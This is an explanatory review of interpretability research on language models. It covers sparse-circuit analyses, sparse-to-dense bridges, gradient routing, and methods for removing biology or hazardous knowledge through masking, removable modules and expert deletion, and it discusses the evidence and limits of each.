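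### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
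2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's output as its key and the type as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always about the same, so the head attends to the token with the strongest key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head copies that token's value to the last token. A positive value favours a closing double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

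Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the attention score is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens. The head then gives the opening mark e^5 / (e^5 + 20), or about 88 per cent, of its attention. If the type is +1 or −1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.88 or −0.88. The detector doesn't distinguish between the two marks, but the circuit needs it because it determines where the head attends.

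The two neurons and the two attention channels (one for queries and keys, one for values) have 41 connections to the rest of the model. This circuit uses only nine, so the neurons and channels may also do other jobs through the remaining 32. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others do not. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 per token, while deleting the head's output raised it by 0.000147. The simple description therefore covers most, but not all, of what the head does.

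### Does pruning change what the parts do?

In a 2026 LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks when size was measured in nodes instead of connections. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin.

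But the search also found circuits for the nonsense task of outputting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". As with masks over random weights, the search had built something that training was unlikely to have taught the model.

Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One responded to women's names in the circuit but to men's names in the full model. Another seemed to classify questions in the circuit, but its activation in the full model did not depend on whether the sentence was a question.

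The most informative test used sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used to search for circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 0.81 on these same-gender sentences, so it was not relying on that shortcut.

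These results don't apply directly to the OpenAI circuits, because the replication used zero ablation. The researcher chose it because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. The researcher attributes the results to the pruning method and doesn't settle whether sparse training is a good idea. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

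The removal test can't settle this question, since a node can matter to the full model and still have a different role in the isolated circuit. Gao and colleagues got better evidence by using a circuit to predict the full model's mistakes. The circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list.

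Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, so the circuit classifies the list as flat, and two give 0.2, so it classifies the list as nested. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake. It also mistook a flat list for a nested one when a comment contained an unmatched bracket, as expected from the circuit.

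### Building a bridge to a dense model

Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This suggests that they might count brackets the way the sparse model does, but a different method could also fail on long lists. For a more direct comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with bridges.

A bridge consists of an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. There is one before every attention layer and MLP block. The training has three aims besides ordinary text prediction:

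- The encoders and decoders should accurately predict the other model's activations.
- If a run starts in the dense model and switches to the sparse one at any single point, the output should stay close to the dense model's.
- The same should hold for a run that starts in the sparse model and switches to the dense one.

A researcher can then find an understandable channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to change the corresponding activations in the dense model. If the channel's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on a contrasting one, the change to the dense activations is

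s · (a′ − a) · d,

where d is the direction that the decoder assigns to the channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and s is a strength between 0 and 1.

Gao and colleagues tried this on a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark and changed its activations to represent a single mark instead. The probability of a closing single mark rose steeply. In another test, they edited a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to output a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker than in the quotation mark test.

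Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The experiments show that researchers can use the bridge to find a direction that controls the dense model's answer. As with editing facts, this control is weak evidence about how the model normally produces that answer. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could use the sparse circuit to predict the effects of several separate interventions on the dense model.

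### Choosing which weights learn from which data

Gradient routing leaves the connections in place and controls where the network learns. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues multiply the gradient on each connection by a number that depends on the example. Multiplying by one leaves the gradient unchanged, and multiplying by zero stops it from passing through. The network still uses all its parts to make a prediction, but only the chosen parts learn from that example.

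In a small test, researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed digits 0 to 4 to half of the 32 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the other half, with a penalty on large values. To check the separation, they trained a new decoder on only the half meant for 5 to 9. It could reconstruct those digits, but its output for 0 to 4 was almost constant. The separation did not happen by default, since a network trained on only one group of digits could still encode the other group quite well.

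They then tried to isolate knowledge of virology in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. During training, they routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Afterwards they deleted those neurons, trained the model briefly on general text to repair the damage, and retrained it on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge returned.

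| Text | Increase in loss after deletion | Increase after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The deletion at first damaged performance on general text more than on virology, so the chosen neurons were not used only for virology. But general ability came back after 32 training steps, while some of the damage to virology remained, and this is the evidence for localisation. The damage also extended well beyond the 20 tokens, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region has learned something useful for the routed examples, the network also uses it on related examples, so other regions are less likely to learn the same thing.

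### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The earlier method blocks gradients at activations, which also changes the gradients that reach other weights. It also lets some weights outside the chosen region learn from the routed data. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients normally, then sets the gradients for the protected weights to zero.

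Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and, in each layer, set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

| Training data | Active weights | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All | Only the biology part |
| A tenth of the other articles | All except the biology part | All except the biology part |
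| The remaining articles | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the biology part to zero. They compared the resulting model with one trained without biology articles, and with one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 99 per cent means that an ordinary model would need only 1 per cent of its training computation to do as well.

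| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Leave out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leave out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models were trained with the same total computation on fewer subjects. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it moderately reduced performance on related subjects. It also made the biology knowledge hard to restore. The masked model needed 350 steps of retraining to regain ordinary performance on biology, the same as the more strictly filtered model. Only 50 steps were needed for a model that had unlearned biology after training through RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of a subject.

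However, the masked model already had an 85 per cent penalty on biology before the deletion. It had never learned the subject well, probably because labelled biology articles could change only a small part of the network. A looser version also let biology articles change some shared weights. Its penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after, which is better evidence that the deleted part contributed an ability the model had.

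Shilov and colleagues also tested absorption by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. A fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, so the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled total. This leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

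These experiments show what the model loses without the biology part, but not how that part works. The part would be useless alone because it learned to work with the rest of the network.

### Removable parts in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add a small MLP module to each layer for every ability they might want to remove. Text about virology, for example, always trains the virology modules and sometimes also trains the shared weights. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave results close to those from training without the corresponding data. One training run can therefore replace several, since each module can be turned on or off.

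In a test on children's stories, removing the module for one topic left the model about as good at that topic as an ordinary model that had completed 61 per cent of its training. For a model that had never seen stories on that topic, the figure was 65 per cent. Much of what a model needs for one kind of story can be learned from other stories, so the module contributes only what is special to its topic.

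Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, apply a similar idea to models that have already finished their initial training. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Their method has four main steps:

1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, and copy them. Weaken the originals.
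2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies among the experts, and general text changes only the originals.
3. Train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
4. Delete the copies, and use a light version of RMU to remove hazardous knowledge that remains elsewhere.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points. After further training on 250 million tokens, the cleaned-up model's score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. The score of a model treated only with RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2.

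This is good evidence that separation can work in a model of useful size. But the need for step 4 shows that some of the hazardous knowledge was outside the new experts. The result is also little evidence of where the original model stored that knowledge, because the training was designed to move it.

### Keeping interactions local

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that neural networks are hard to interpret because so many features interact. They propose a more radical design, in which nodes would communicate less and each would compute more internally, with a penalty for complicated interactions.

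They start from generalised additive models, which have the form

y = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn).

If a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's contribution is easy to isolate. But a model of the form f1(x1) + f2(x2) can't compute even XOR. Whatever f1 and f2 are, its outputs on (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as its outputs on (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas XOR requires totals of 0 and 2. The model needs another term that depends on both inputs, and the number of possible interaction terms grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

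The paper makes an argument and surveys hardware but reports no experiments. It compares types of hardware by computing power per node, energy use and technological maturity, none of which measures whether a trained system's parts can be isolated. The closest experimental evidence it cites is Brain-Inspired Modular Training, a method by Liu and colleagues that penalises connections between neurons. The method made small networks more modular but slightly less accurate.

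Making nodes more powerful could also just hide the problem. If a single node computes XOR, the computation is easy to locate, but someone still has to explain how the node does it.

### What does a separable network tell us about ordinary ones?

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the few nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but never close it. They also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, a larger model was more capable and easier to interpret, but making a model sparser without changing its size reduced its ability.

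Even if sparse models took less compute to train, a dense model might work differently because its connections aren't restricted. Gao and colleagues reply that transformers may learn similar circuits whether they are sparse or dense. If so, researchers could study sparse models about as capable as GPT-3 to learn what to look for in larger models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train new models is a drawback, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are "really clean".

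There is some evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. The tokens they predict poorly overlap about as much as those of two dense models with different random starting points. But two models can make similar errors for different reasons, and the bridges have so far linked only small models on simple tasks.

Later work also suggests that sparsity alone may not be enough. According to the subtitle of *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular but not its computation. However, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 workshop paper, looks for the meaning of individual weights across all the training data. This is a better test of whether each weight has a single function than looking at one task at a time.

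The objection matters less for gradient routing, because a developer who wants to remove an ability only needs the method to work in the model it was used on. The objection would matter if someone used the result to argue that ordinary training also puts knowledge of biology in one place.
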